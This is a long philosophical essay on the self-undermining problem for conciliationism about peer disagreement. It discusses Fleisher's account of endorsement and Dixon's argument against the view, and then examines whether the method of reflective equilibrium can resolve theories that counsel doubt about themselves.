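A researcher can rationally endorse a theory while giving it a credence below .5, or a lower credence than she gives a rival. On Fleisher's account, only evidence can justify a belief, but other considerations can help justify an endorsement, such as that the theory is easy to test or that too few people are working on it. Fleisher's *A Defense of Endorsement* gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who pursued the theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers when the consensus was that it was false, and who turned out to be right.

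The same paper limits what endorsement permits. A philosopher who endorses conciliationism may assert at a conference that it is the correct theory of disagreement, because her audience expects an argument and will not simply take her word for it. But endorsement alone does not entitle her to report an experimental result or say what other people have written. Listeners rely on such statements as testimony, so making them requires something like belief or knowledge. Outside research, when she bets, builds something or advises a government, she should go by her beliefs and credences.

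Elizabeth Jackson objects that defending a theory without believing it is spineless, as when a speaker defends a theory in her talk and admits over drinks afterwards that she is only 40 per cent confident of it. Fleisher answers that people like Marshall and Warren need courage to stand by a theory that the evidence does not yet favour. He also denies that the speaker is insincere, because sincerity means not intending to deceive, and her colleagues know what sort of assertion to expect. He concedes that her paper may mislead outsiders.

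Endorsement gives the conciliationist a good reply to the charge of self-undermining. The critic has to assume that people must give up any theory they are not justified in believing. Fleisher rejects this assumption, because it would require scientists to abandon most new theories before anyone had tested them properly.

He also rejects the inconsistency argument's assumption that people should follow whichever theory they are most confident of. Endorsement seems to help less here. If credences should respond only to evidence, a philosopher cannot use conciliationism's lack of defenders as a reason to set her credence in internalism at .52. She can infer from conciliationism that .52 is the right credence, but she would then only be endorsing that conclusion. Endorsement explains how she may defend conciliationism, but she needs a separate reply to premise 3, such as Christensen's, to explain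 how she may keep applying it to her own beliefs.

*Conciliationism and Fictionalism* proposes a different substitute for belief. It draws on the philosopher Hans Vaihinger to suggest that we treat disputed commitments as fictions, which we justify by their usefulness rather than by evidence. One fiction can be useful without making its rivals less useful, whereas evidence for one belief often counts against rival beliefs. This might suit some disputed commitments, but conciliationists cannot treat their own theory as a fiction, because the diner could decline to adopt it, just as the diner could decline a mere proposal.

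### Dixon's argument that conciliationism is hopeless

Dixon thinks that all such replies are bound to fail. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A defence of conciliationism against the charge of self-undermining is adequate only if peers do not dispute its premises or reasoning.
2. Peers almost certainly dispute the premises or reasoning of every such defence.
3. So almost certainly no such defence is adequate.
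4. Peers also dispute every argument that conciliationists can accept the charge and live with it, so those arguments fail in the same way.
5. So conciliationism will almost certainly never be justified.
6. If someone is not justified in believing a theory, and is justified in believing that she almost certainly never will be, she ought to disbelieve it.
7. So everyone ought to disbelieve conciliationism.

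Dixon calls a defence adequate if nothing defeats it by the conciliationist's own standard. A sound defence could therefore still be inadequate.

He supports step 2 with examples from the literature. Christensen, Decker and Littlejohn all reject Elga's argument for an exemption. Christensen rejects Frances's rule of thumb, and Weintraub rejects Christensen's defence of following a theory one doubts. Elga could also exempt the premises of his own argument from conciliation, but he would need an argument for this further exemption, and peers would dispute that argument too.

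Step 4 is weaker, at least as an argument against endorsement. Dixon reasons that defenders of steadfast views think conciliationism is false, so they will think that nobody should endorse it. But an opponent of conciliationism can still want it to have able defenders, just as a prosecutor who is sure that the defendant is guilty can want her to have a good lawyer.

Dixon has better evidence of disagreement in the work of Lara Buchak and Jackson, who agree that such theories are worth pursuing but think people can go on believing them. In one of Jackson's examples, a reliable witness says that a bus from the Blue Bus fleet hit a pedestrian. You then learn that only 5 per cent of the buses in that part of the city belong to the fleet. According to Jackson, you may keep your belief that it was a Blue Bus while lowering your credence, and a conciliationist may do the same with her theory. Dixon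 replies that this is in effect a steadfast view, since it lets people keep their beliefs when peers disagree.

Conciliationism is about beliefs and credences, not endorsements, but Dixon argues that this dispute still matters because the conciliationist needs to believe that endorsing her theory is rational, and the dispute defeats this belief. It is not clear that she needs this belief. Marshall and Warren could rationally pursue their theory without any view about what makes pursuing it rational. Dixon worries that if the conciliationist may merely endorse the claim that endorsing her theory is rational, a flat-earther could defend himself in the same way. But the flat-earther fails Fleisher's test anyway, because people know that the earth is not flat.

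Dixon also considers whether the conciliationist could stop treating steadfast philosophers as peers, on the ground that they mishandled the original dispute about conciliationism, and so ignore their views on endorsement. He replies that the order of the disputes would then matter. If the two sides had argued about endorsement first, she would have had to give up endorsing the theory but could later have gone on believing it, even though she would have ended up with the same evidence. This seems a good reason to keep treating steadfast philosophers as peers.

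### The reply in *More Hope for Conciliationism*

Justin rejects step 1. Justin defends a version of conciliationism with three parts: equal weight for peers who actually disagree, an independence principle, and the claim that evidence that someone is unreliable about a question bears on her belief about that question.

Justin does not say exactly how such evidence should change the belief, and the reply to Dixon depends on leaving this open. If peers must suspend belief whenever they disagree, any dispute about a premise defeats it, as step 1 requires. If they should average their credences, some disputes do not defeat it. A philosopher with a credence of .9 in a premise who meets an undecided peer with a credence of .5 ends up at .7. A few determined opponents may also leave the average fairly high, as in the earlier example of ten philosophers whose credences averaged .74.

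Dixon anticipates this reply and thinks such cases are unlikely outliers. Conciliationists disagree about how to state their theory, and philosophers also dispute whether a high credence is enough for belief. Another difficulty is that a defence usually has several premises. If averaging leaves someone with a credence of .74 in each of three independent premises, her credence that all three are true is only about .41.

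But if averaging leaves her with a credence of .74 in conciliationism, she may not need a defence, because the theory has not undermined itself. Justin therefore shows that step 1 is not always true, though neither Justin nor Dixon reports how opinion about conciliationism is distributed. Justin's stated aim is only to keep conciliationism viable as a working hypothesis. People do not have to believe their working hypotheses, so this is close to what Fleisher allows.

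### Whether permanent doubt is a reason for disbelief

Even if steps 1 to 5 are correct, step 6 is false as it stands. The earlier example of the number of people on a beach one day in 1300 shows why. Nobody will ever be justified in believing that the number was even, so by step 6 we should all believe that it was odd. But nobody will ever be justified in believing that it was odd either, so we should also believe that it was even.

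The same thing happens with conciliationism. If lasting dissent means nobody will ever be justified in believing the theory, it also means nobody will ever be justified in believing it false, because its defenders are peers too. By the standard Dixon uses against the theory, people should suspend judgment, but Step 7 requires them to disbelieve it.

Dixon compares step 6 with the principle that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence. Physicists searched extensively for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Their failure to find it is a good reason to think it does not exist, because they would probably have found it if it had existed. If they had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real ether, their failure should lower a credence of .5 in its existence to about .09.

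Philosophers would probably keep disagreeing about conciliationism whether or not it was true. If the chance of lasting dissent is .95 when the theory is true and .97 when it is false, learning that dissent will last should lower a credence of .5 only to about .495. Dixon says we should abandon a view if we have strong reasons to be pessimistic that it "will turn out to be correct". But his evidence supports pessimism about whether philosophers will ever agree on conciliationism, which has very little to do with whether it is correct.

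"Abandon" could also mean stopping work on the theory. Dixon grants that people might have moral or practical reasons to keep fighting global warming even if they were almost certain to fail, but he sets these reasons aside because they are not about what to believe. Fleisher gives a different kind of reason for pursuing a theory, one that concerns the success of inquiry. Philosophers can learn which views are consistent with one another by working on a theory even if they will never agree about it.

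Dixon's own argument also relies on premises that peers dispute. Justin rejects step 1. Fleisher denies that people must give up every theory they are not justified in believing. Fleisher says it would be a problem if nobody could rationally believe conciliationism even in principle, but Dixon admits he has not shown that nobody could. A conciliationist should therefore lose some confidence in steps 1 and 6, and so in the conclusion that she ought to disbelieve her theory.

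Dixon can reply that he is only working out what conciliationists are committed to, and that he does not have to conciliate with his critics. But conciliationists are not committed to step 6, because it is not part of their theory. Opponents of conciliationism think that a defence can be good even if peers dispute it, so they have no reason to accept step 1. Someone undecided about conciliationism cannot simply accept step 5, because it assumes that lasting dissent removes a person's justification, which is much of what she is undecided about.

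Steps 1 to 3 still pose a problem for the conciliationist if opinion is as evenly divided as Dixon thinks. She cannot be confident of any reply that many of her peers reject, including this reply to Dixon, although on Fleisher's account she is permitted to publish it.

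## Reflective equilibrium as the method of epistemology

Conciliationists and their critics argue in much the same way. They compare general principles with judgments about people such as the diner and Aisha, and when a principle conflicts with a judgment, they revise whichever seems less credible. Philosophers call this the method of reflective equilibrium, and many think it is the only method epistemology has. If so, it should help us decide what to do with a theory that supports doubt about itself. Using it for this is difficult, partly because the method has a similar problem.

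### Rules and inferences that support each other

Nelson Goodman described the method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), where he asked what justifies rules of inference. We justify a particular deduction by showing that it follows a valid rule, but we justify the rule by showing that it fits the deductions we accept. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but he thought the circle was virtuous, and that rules and inferences need no justification beyond the agreement we reach between them.

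Suppose a student accepts the rule that we may infer "A" from "if A, then B" and "B". The rule allows her to infer from a wet street that it has rained. She drops it when she remembers that street cleaners also leave the street wet. Later she meets a quiet, bookish man and thinks he is more likely to be a librarian who plays chess than to be a librarian. This conflicts with the rule that "A and B" is never more probable than "A". She finds the rule more convincing than her judgment about the man, so this time she keeps the rule.

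John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he used it to defend principles of justice. Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, divides it into three stages. People first collect their initial judgments about a subject. They then look for principles that, if simply applied, would have led them to the same judgments. Finally, they go back and forth between the two, adding, dropping and revising until everything coheres. Defenders usually regard complete equilibrium as an ideal that people may never reach.

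In a narrow equilibrium, people match principles to their initial judgments and make only small corrections. Rawls preferred a wide equilibrium, in which they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields. An epistemologist seeking a narrow equilibrium might look for a principle that fits her verdicts about the diner, the sleepless doctor and the hypoxic pilot. For a wide one, she would also have to consider the right-reasons view, probability theory and psychologists' findings about self-assessment, any of which might change her mind about the pilot.

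According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Norman Daniels added the constraint that background theories should support a principle on grounds partly independent of the judgments the principle was meant to fit. Otherwise they add nothing to the support it already had. Daniels was writing about justice, but the constraint also matters for self-doubt. Conciliationists often use the ban on akrasia to explain why the sleepless doctor should lose confidence in her diagnosis. If the only reason to accept the ban is that it gives the right verdict about people like her, the ban adds no support for conciliationism. Titelbaum offers an independent reason by arguing that the ban follows from the meaning of "rational".

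Rawls also let people start only from "considered judgments", which they make with confidence when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. This filter resembles a principle about higher-order evidence, because it excludes judgments made in bad conditions even if they are correct. A defender of the right-reasons view could object to it for the same reason that he lets Aisha trust her calculation.

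Schmidt (2024), in *Defining the method of reflective equilibrium*, treats the filter as an optional addition, which its supporters should defend by using a simpler version of the method. The simplest version has four rules:

1. Start from what you actually believe, together with any theories you think worth considering.
2. Treat every belief as open to revision.
3. Consider everything you would find relevant on reflection, as far as time allows, and compare whole systems of belief instead of settling each conflict separately.
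4. Choose the system that seems most plausible to you as a whole.

### Whether the method can justify itself

In *Why Reflective Equilibrium?* (2014), Eng asks whether Rawls's method can justify its own choice as a method. Eng thinks a method is worth little if philosophers merely postulate it, and that any defence of it should hold up when they apply the method to itself. Eng compares reflective equilibrium with Immanuel Kant's "transcendental deduction", which tries to show that we are entitled to use certain concepts because we could not have experience without them. The last article in the series, *Why Reflective Equilibrium? III* (2014), concludes that reflective equilibrium fails the test and treats it as a "heuristic tool" that may help people find principles but does not justify them.

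Schmidt replies that every method of this kind has the same difficulty:

1. We can justify a method of justification only by using some method.
2. If we use a different method, we are ultimately relying on that one, and need to justify it too.
3. So, unless we go on for ever, we must at some point let a method justify itself or leave it unjustified.

Schmidt admits that self-justification is "not epistemically ideal", because people have to accept the method before justifying it. Schmidt's earlier book, *Reflective Equilibrium as a Form of Life* (2022), similarly calls it not completely satisfactory. But Schmidt thinks it is acceptable, because people who apply the method to itself must consider every relevant criticism and may find that the method defeats itself.

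A positive result can be weak evidence even when a negative one was possible. Lewis's fortune-teller could have seen "No" in her crystal ball, but seeing "Yes" is still no reason to trust it. Reflective equilibrium does better because its users have to answer other people's objections. However, they judge those objections by what seems plausible to them, so someone with very poor judgment may dismiss good ones.

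The method could defeat itself. Suppose an epistemologist uses it and concludes that a method justifies beliefs only if it usually leads people to the truth. She then learns that careful people who use reflective equilibrium reach so many incompatible views that most of those views must be wrong. The most plausible system for her now includes the claim that reflective equilibrium justifies nothing. If that claim is true, the method has not justified her in believing it, so she is in much the same position as the sceptic whose argument undermines itself along with everything else.

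In a 2015 study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about them, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders of wide equilibrium can treat this finding as part of psychology and give less weight to the affected judgments. But they would then be lowering their confidence in response to evidence of their own unreliability, as conciliationists recommend. A strict defender of the right-reasons view would presumably say that philosophers who judged the cases correctly may ignore the study.

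Schmidt's second rule also conflicts with Elga's claim that every fundamental method must be dogmatic about its own correctness, because people who treat every belief as revisable must be prepared to give up the method itself. If Elga is right, reflective equilibrium is either inconsistent or not fundamental. Yet Elga seems to have used something like it to reach his own view. He found that a general principle about disagreement led to a contradiction, and he revised the principle while keeping most of the verdicts that had made it attractive. If we can trust that reasoning, a non-dogmatic method can support a conclusion about what all fundamental methods must be like.

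### When careful people reach different equilibria

In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich (1988) takes Goodman to mean that a rule of inference is justified if and only if it is in reflective equilibrium. Stich's main counterexample is the gambler's fallacy. Many people who play dice think that a total of seven becomes more likely each time it fails to come up, although with two fair dice its chance is 1/6 on every throw. The rule fits the inferences they make, and they accept it when someone states it. Some nineteenth-century logic textbooks even endorsed a version of it. On Goodman's account, these players are justified in believing that a seven has become more likely.

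One might reply that the players would give up the rule in a wide equilibrium, once they had thought about what could make a die "remember" its earlier throws. Stich grants that it is hard to say what anyone would believe in a wide equilibrium. But someone could surely reach one that included an absurd rule, particularly since many people have outlandish philosophical views that might support it. Counting only experts' equilibria does not help, because a whole community of experts could fall under the influence of an ideology or drugs.

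These examples count strongly against the view that justification consists in reflective equilibrium. They count less against the view, which Stich sets aside, that equilibrium is good evidence of justification. They also count less against Schmidt's view that the method provides only an internal kind of justification, an entitlement to believe something in light of one's other beliefs. A player who has thought as hard as he can about dice may have that entitlement and still reason badly.

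Stich worries more generally that people in another culture might reason differently from us and also have different standards for good reasoning. Even if each group's reasoning meets its own standards, that doesn't settle how we should reason. He suggests that we could assess the standards by other things people value, such as having true beliefs or being able to predict and control nature. Modini, who would rather be right than rational, in effect does this.

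Critics have also objected that it is arbitrary to rely on one's own intuitions, or those of one's culture, rather than other people's. Cath answers that users of the method begin with the claim that Aisha should lose confidence, rather than treating the fact that they have this intuition as evidence. Starting from what they themselves think is not arbitrary, because they have nowhere else to start.

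This is a good defence of people's starting points, but it does not settle what they should do when they find that equally careful people have reached different conclusions. According to Schmidt, a wide equilibrium has to take account of the opinions of peers and experts, so two philosophers who learn that their equilibria conflict still have to consider each other's views. How much either should revise their own view depends on the correct theory of disagreement, and they may disagree about which theory that is.

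If Connie's equilibrium includes the equal weight view and Steadman's includes a steadfast view, only Connie has to change hers when they learn that they disagree. Steadman's equilibrium is more stable, but that is no evidence that it is correct, since someone who followed the rule "believe whatever the astrologer predicts, and never doubt this rule" wouldn't have to change their view either.

When two people reach different equilibria, T. M. Scanlon, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows on this point, suggests looking for where they diverged. They may have started from different judgments, considered different principles or made different revisions, and one of them may now want to change something. If neither does, Scanlon is willing to say that the two equilibria are equally justified. He may be right, but a steadfast philosopher can accept this much more easily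 than a conciliationist can. If Connie agrees that Steadman's view is as well justified as hers, she has the usual conciliationist reason to doubt her own.

### What each position gives up

The dispute about self-undermining theories is a good test of the method because everyone in it has to revise something. Four commitments conflict: that Aisha should lose confidence about her fuel, that akrasia is irrational, that a theory of rational belief applies to itself, and that a correct theory never makes incompatible demands. The table compares how some of the main positions treat these commitments. None of the philosophers in the table presents the dispute this way.

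| Position | Aisha should lose confidence | Akrasia is irrational | The theory applies to itself | No incompatible demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga's exemption | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up for disagreement about disagreement | Keeps |
| Titelbaum's right-reasons view | Gives up if she calculated correctly | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps, but allows that there may be dilemmas |
| Matheson's priority rule | Gives up if she has come to prefer a theory that lets her stay confident | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
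| Christensen in 2013 | Keeps | Keeps as one ideal among others | Keeps | Gives up when ideals conflict |
| Christensen in 2021 and 2026 | Keeps | Gives up as a general rule | Keeps | Keeps |

The choice between these positions depends on how credible each commitment is and what giving it up would lead to, not on how many commitments each position keeps. Elga gives up only one, but he has to accept that people may be certain of a disputed philosophical thesis. Cath notes that defenders of reflective equilibrium say less than one might like about how to resolve conflicts, although many think we should consider both how firmly we hold a judgment and how powerful a principle is.

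The verdict that Aisha should not fly on is very firm, since even someone who has never heard of akrasia or conciliationism can see it. The general ban on akrasia seems less secure, because the dartboard and Chen's logic problem count against it for reasons unconnected with conciliationism. This favours Christensen's later position. But Titelbaum, who thinks the meaning of "rational" guarantees the ban, could answer that we should keep the ban and explain away our verdicts about these examples.

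Some critics would say that the method is no help here. Each side can describe its own position as a reflective equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Peter Singer's complaint that the wide version of the method is "close to vacuous". Scanlon accepts much of this charge, but points out that the method does not allow anyone to declare a class of judgments justified on some other basis before the process begins, or to leave out a class of considered judgments. This would prevent a philosopher from claiming at the outset to see directly that the equal weight view is true, and so to have no need to weigh the objections to it.

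### An argument that would refute too much

Christensen's earliest reply to the charge of self-undermining was that it would rule out too many plausible principles. Dixon points out that Christensen had made this reply by 2009 and by 2013 no longer thought it adequate. The reply is itself a use of reflective equilibrium, since it rejects a general argument because of what that argument implies about a particular principle:

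1. If the four premises of the inconsistency argument are true, Minimal Humility is false.
2. Minimal Humility is more credible than the four premises taken together.
3. So at least one of the four premises is probably false.

The student reasoned similarly when she dropped a rule of inference because it implied that a wet street meant rain. Here the "judgment" is itself a general principle, but Rawls allowed considered judgments at every level of generality. A critic who finds the premises more credible than Minimal Humility can just as consistently reason in the opposite direction, as the student did when she kept the rule about probabilities and gave up her judgment about the librarian.

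An example shows why the reply is reasonable but incomplete. Suppose someone has a credence of .95 in Minimal Humility. Since the four premises together imply that it is false, her credence that all four are true can be at most .05, so her doubts about the individual premises must add up to at least .95. But she could divide those doubts evenly and have a credence of about .76 in each premise. She would then be almost certain that the argument fails while finding each premise more likely true than false.

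So she cannot use her confidence in Minimal Humility to decide whether to exempt her theory from its own scope, accept conflicting ideals or allow akrasia. She needs evidence about the individual premises. Chitra's confidence about her sandwich is such evidence, because it suggests that people may sometimes doubt that a belief is rational without having to revise it.

### Cases first or methods first

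Dixon distinguishes two views about the order of justification, using terms that go back to Roderick Chisholm. Particularists think that judgments about particular cases justify general methods, and methodists think the reverse. For particularists, the verdict that the diners in the restaurant bill case should lose confidence supports conciliationism, while for methodists, conciliationism supports the verdict.

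Dixon thinks conciliationism has a counterintuitive consequence whether particularism or methodism is right. If particularism is right, even the restaurant case cannot adequately justify the disputed theory. If methodism is right, the conciliationist is not justified in believing that the diners should conciliate, because she is not justified in believing her theory.

The methodist half of this argument assumes that only conciliationism could support the verdict, and Dixon does not defend this assumption. Moderate steadfast theories can also imply that the diners should lose confidence. A methodist who is unsure which of these theories is correct could still be confident of the verdict they share. She would have to abandon it only if she gave substantial credence to theories that contradict it, such as the right-reasons view.

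Particularism suits Christensen's more recent work better. If people like Stu can see, without any theory of rational belief, that they may have miscalculated, doubts about such a theory need not undermine that judgment.

On Goodman's account, support runs in both directions between theories and verdicts about cases, so the account is neither particularist nor methodist. The verdict about the diners makes conciliationism more credible, and conciliationism makes the verdict slightly more credible by explaining it. So it seems that a philosopher who comes to doubt conciliationism should lose only a little confidence in the verdict, because she also believed it for other reasons. But she cannot use her confidence in the verdict to restore her confidence in the theory, because her critics know the restaurant case as well as she does, and many accept her verdict while rejecting her theory.

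### Principles that fit but that nobody may believe

Suppose a conciliationist has gone through the whole process and arrives at these four claims:

1. Aisha and the diner should lose confidence in their answers.
2. This is because people should lose confidence in a claim when they have good independent evidence that they may have misjudged it, including dissent from peers.
3. About half of the able philosophers who have studied claim 2 reject it.
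4. So anyone who knows about this dissent, and has no independent reason to discount it, should not be confident of claim 2.

The four claims are consistent, and all of them might be true. Claim 2 explains claim 1, and together with claim 3 it supports claim 4. She seems to have reached an equilibrium between principles and cases. But if she is confident of all four and knows of no reason to discount the dissent, she is violating claim 4.

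Cath does not discuss theories that undermine themselves, but his account shows why it is difficult to say whether she is in reflective equilibrium. When defenders of the method say that our beliefs should be in equilibrium, they mean that the contents of the beliefs should fit together. A principle has to account for the assumed truth of the claim that Aisha should lose confidence, not for the psychological fact that we believe this claim. Cath adds that people should change their states of belief to match the revised contents, so that they end up believing the claims they have arrived at. This last step is normally straightforward, but here one of the claims implies that she must not take it.

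If equilibrium requires only that the contents of a person's beliefs fit together, the conciliationist's theory meets the requirement. But then the method doesn't help people work out what to believe, which Cath says is its purpose, because it has led the conciliationist to a theory that she should not believe even though it might be true. If equilibrium also requires that a person could rationally hold the whole set of beliefs, she has not reached it. Her failure to reach it is not evidence of a mistake in the four claims, however, since she might have reached equilibrium with the same first two if her colleagues had agreed with her.

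Some definitions of equilibrium already require more than beliefs whose contents fit together. Baumberger and Brun think that a position must be stable under the competing pulls of a person's initial commitments and her aims in inquiry, and that enough of her commitments must have some credibility apart from their coherence. Conciliationism might meet both conditions, because the verdict about the diner in the restaurant case is credible by itself. In Kauppinen and Hirvelä's *Reflective Equilibrium*, "equilibrium" requires a harmonious set of beliefs, and "reflective" requires knowing why and how those beliefs support one another. The knowledge requirement is harder for the conciliationist to meet. Her peers also dispute how far the restaurant case supports her theory, so by her own standard she may not know that it does.

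She could instead seek an equilibrium among credences. Schmidt leaves open whether the method is about beliefs, credences or some other attitude. She could be .95 confident of claim 1 and only .5 confident of claim 2, provided she thinks that if claim 2 is false, some other theory probably explains claim 1. Her own theory would then forbid none of her beliefs. The drawback is that she would have firm verdicts about cases but believe no general principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard view is that an equilibrium needs principles. But the index to Rawls's *Political Liberalism* defines it simply as agreement among judgments at all levels of generality, which seems to allow an equilibrium like hers.

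Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a related problem in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010). They imagine someone calm, well informed and disinterested who confidently judges that morality requires people to kill at random from time to time. This person might apply the method perfectly and still believe this. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the method can lead people to unreasonable beliefs, and that its defenders might have to require people to start only from judgments they are already justified in holding.

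Cath replies that we can imagine Bill in two ways. If his other moral beliefs are like ours, his belief about killing will conflict with nearly all of them and he will soon have to give it up. If his other beliefs are equally strange, or if he is far more confident of this one than of the rest, he may keep it, but he is then so different from us that his belief is no longer obviously unreasonable *for him*. Stich had heard a similar response to the gambler's fallacy in conversation in the 1980s but had never seen anyone defend it in print. Cath adds that requiring justified starting points would not solve the problem, because a justified belief can be false and might even be as perverse as Bill's.

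The conciliationist's problem is different from Bill's, and neither side's proposal solves it. Requiring justified starting points does not help, because her verdict about the diner is as well justified as any in epistemology. Cath's defence of Bill does not help either. Bill may be reasonable by his own lights because nothing else he believes counts strongly against his conclusion, but the conciliationist believes that half of her peers reject hers, which counts against being confident of it. Her example therefore gives a separate reason to think that a fit between contents is not enough to justify belief, one that doesn't depend on anyone having bizarre moral opinions.

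We might therefore add to the method the condition that a set of beliefs is in equilibrium only if it does not imply that its holder should give up any of them. But this condition is a linking principle that resembles the ban on akrasia, and philosophers who reject that ban will not want it. For example, it would exclude Chitra's combination of beliefs about her sandwich, which Christensen thinks is reasonable.

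The conciliationist does not need to settle whether akrasia is ever rational to see that she should not be confident of her theory. Able colleagues disagree with her, which is evidence that her theory is mistaken, whereas Chitra has no reason to think her belief about the sandwich is false. This makes the conciliationist more like Anya, the tired resident, who should lose confidence even if akrasia is sometimes rational.
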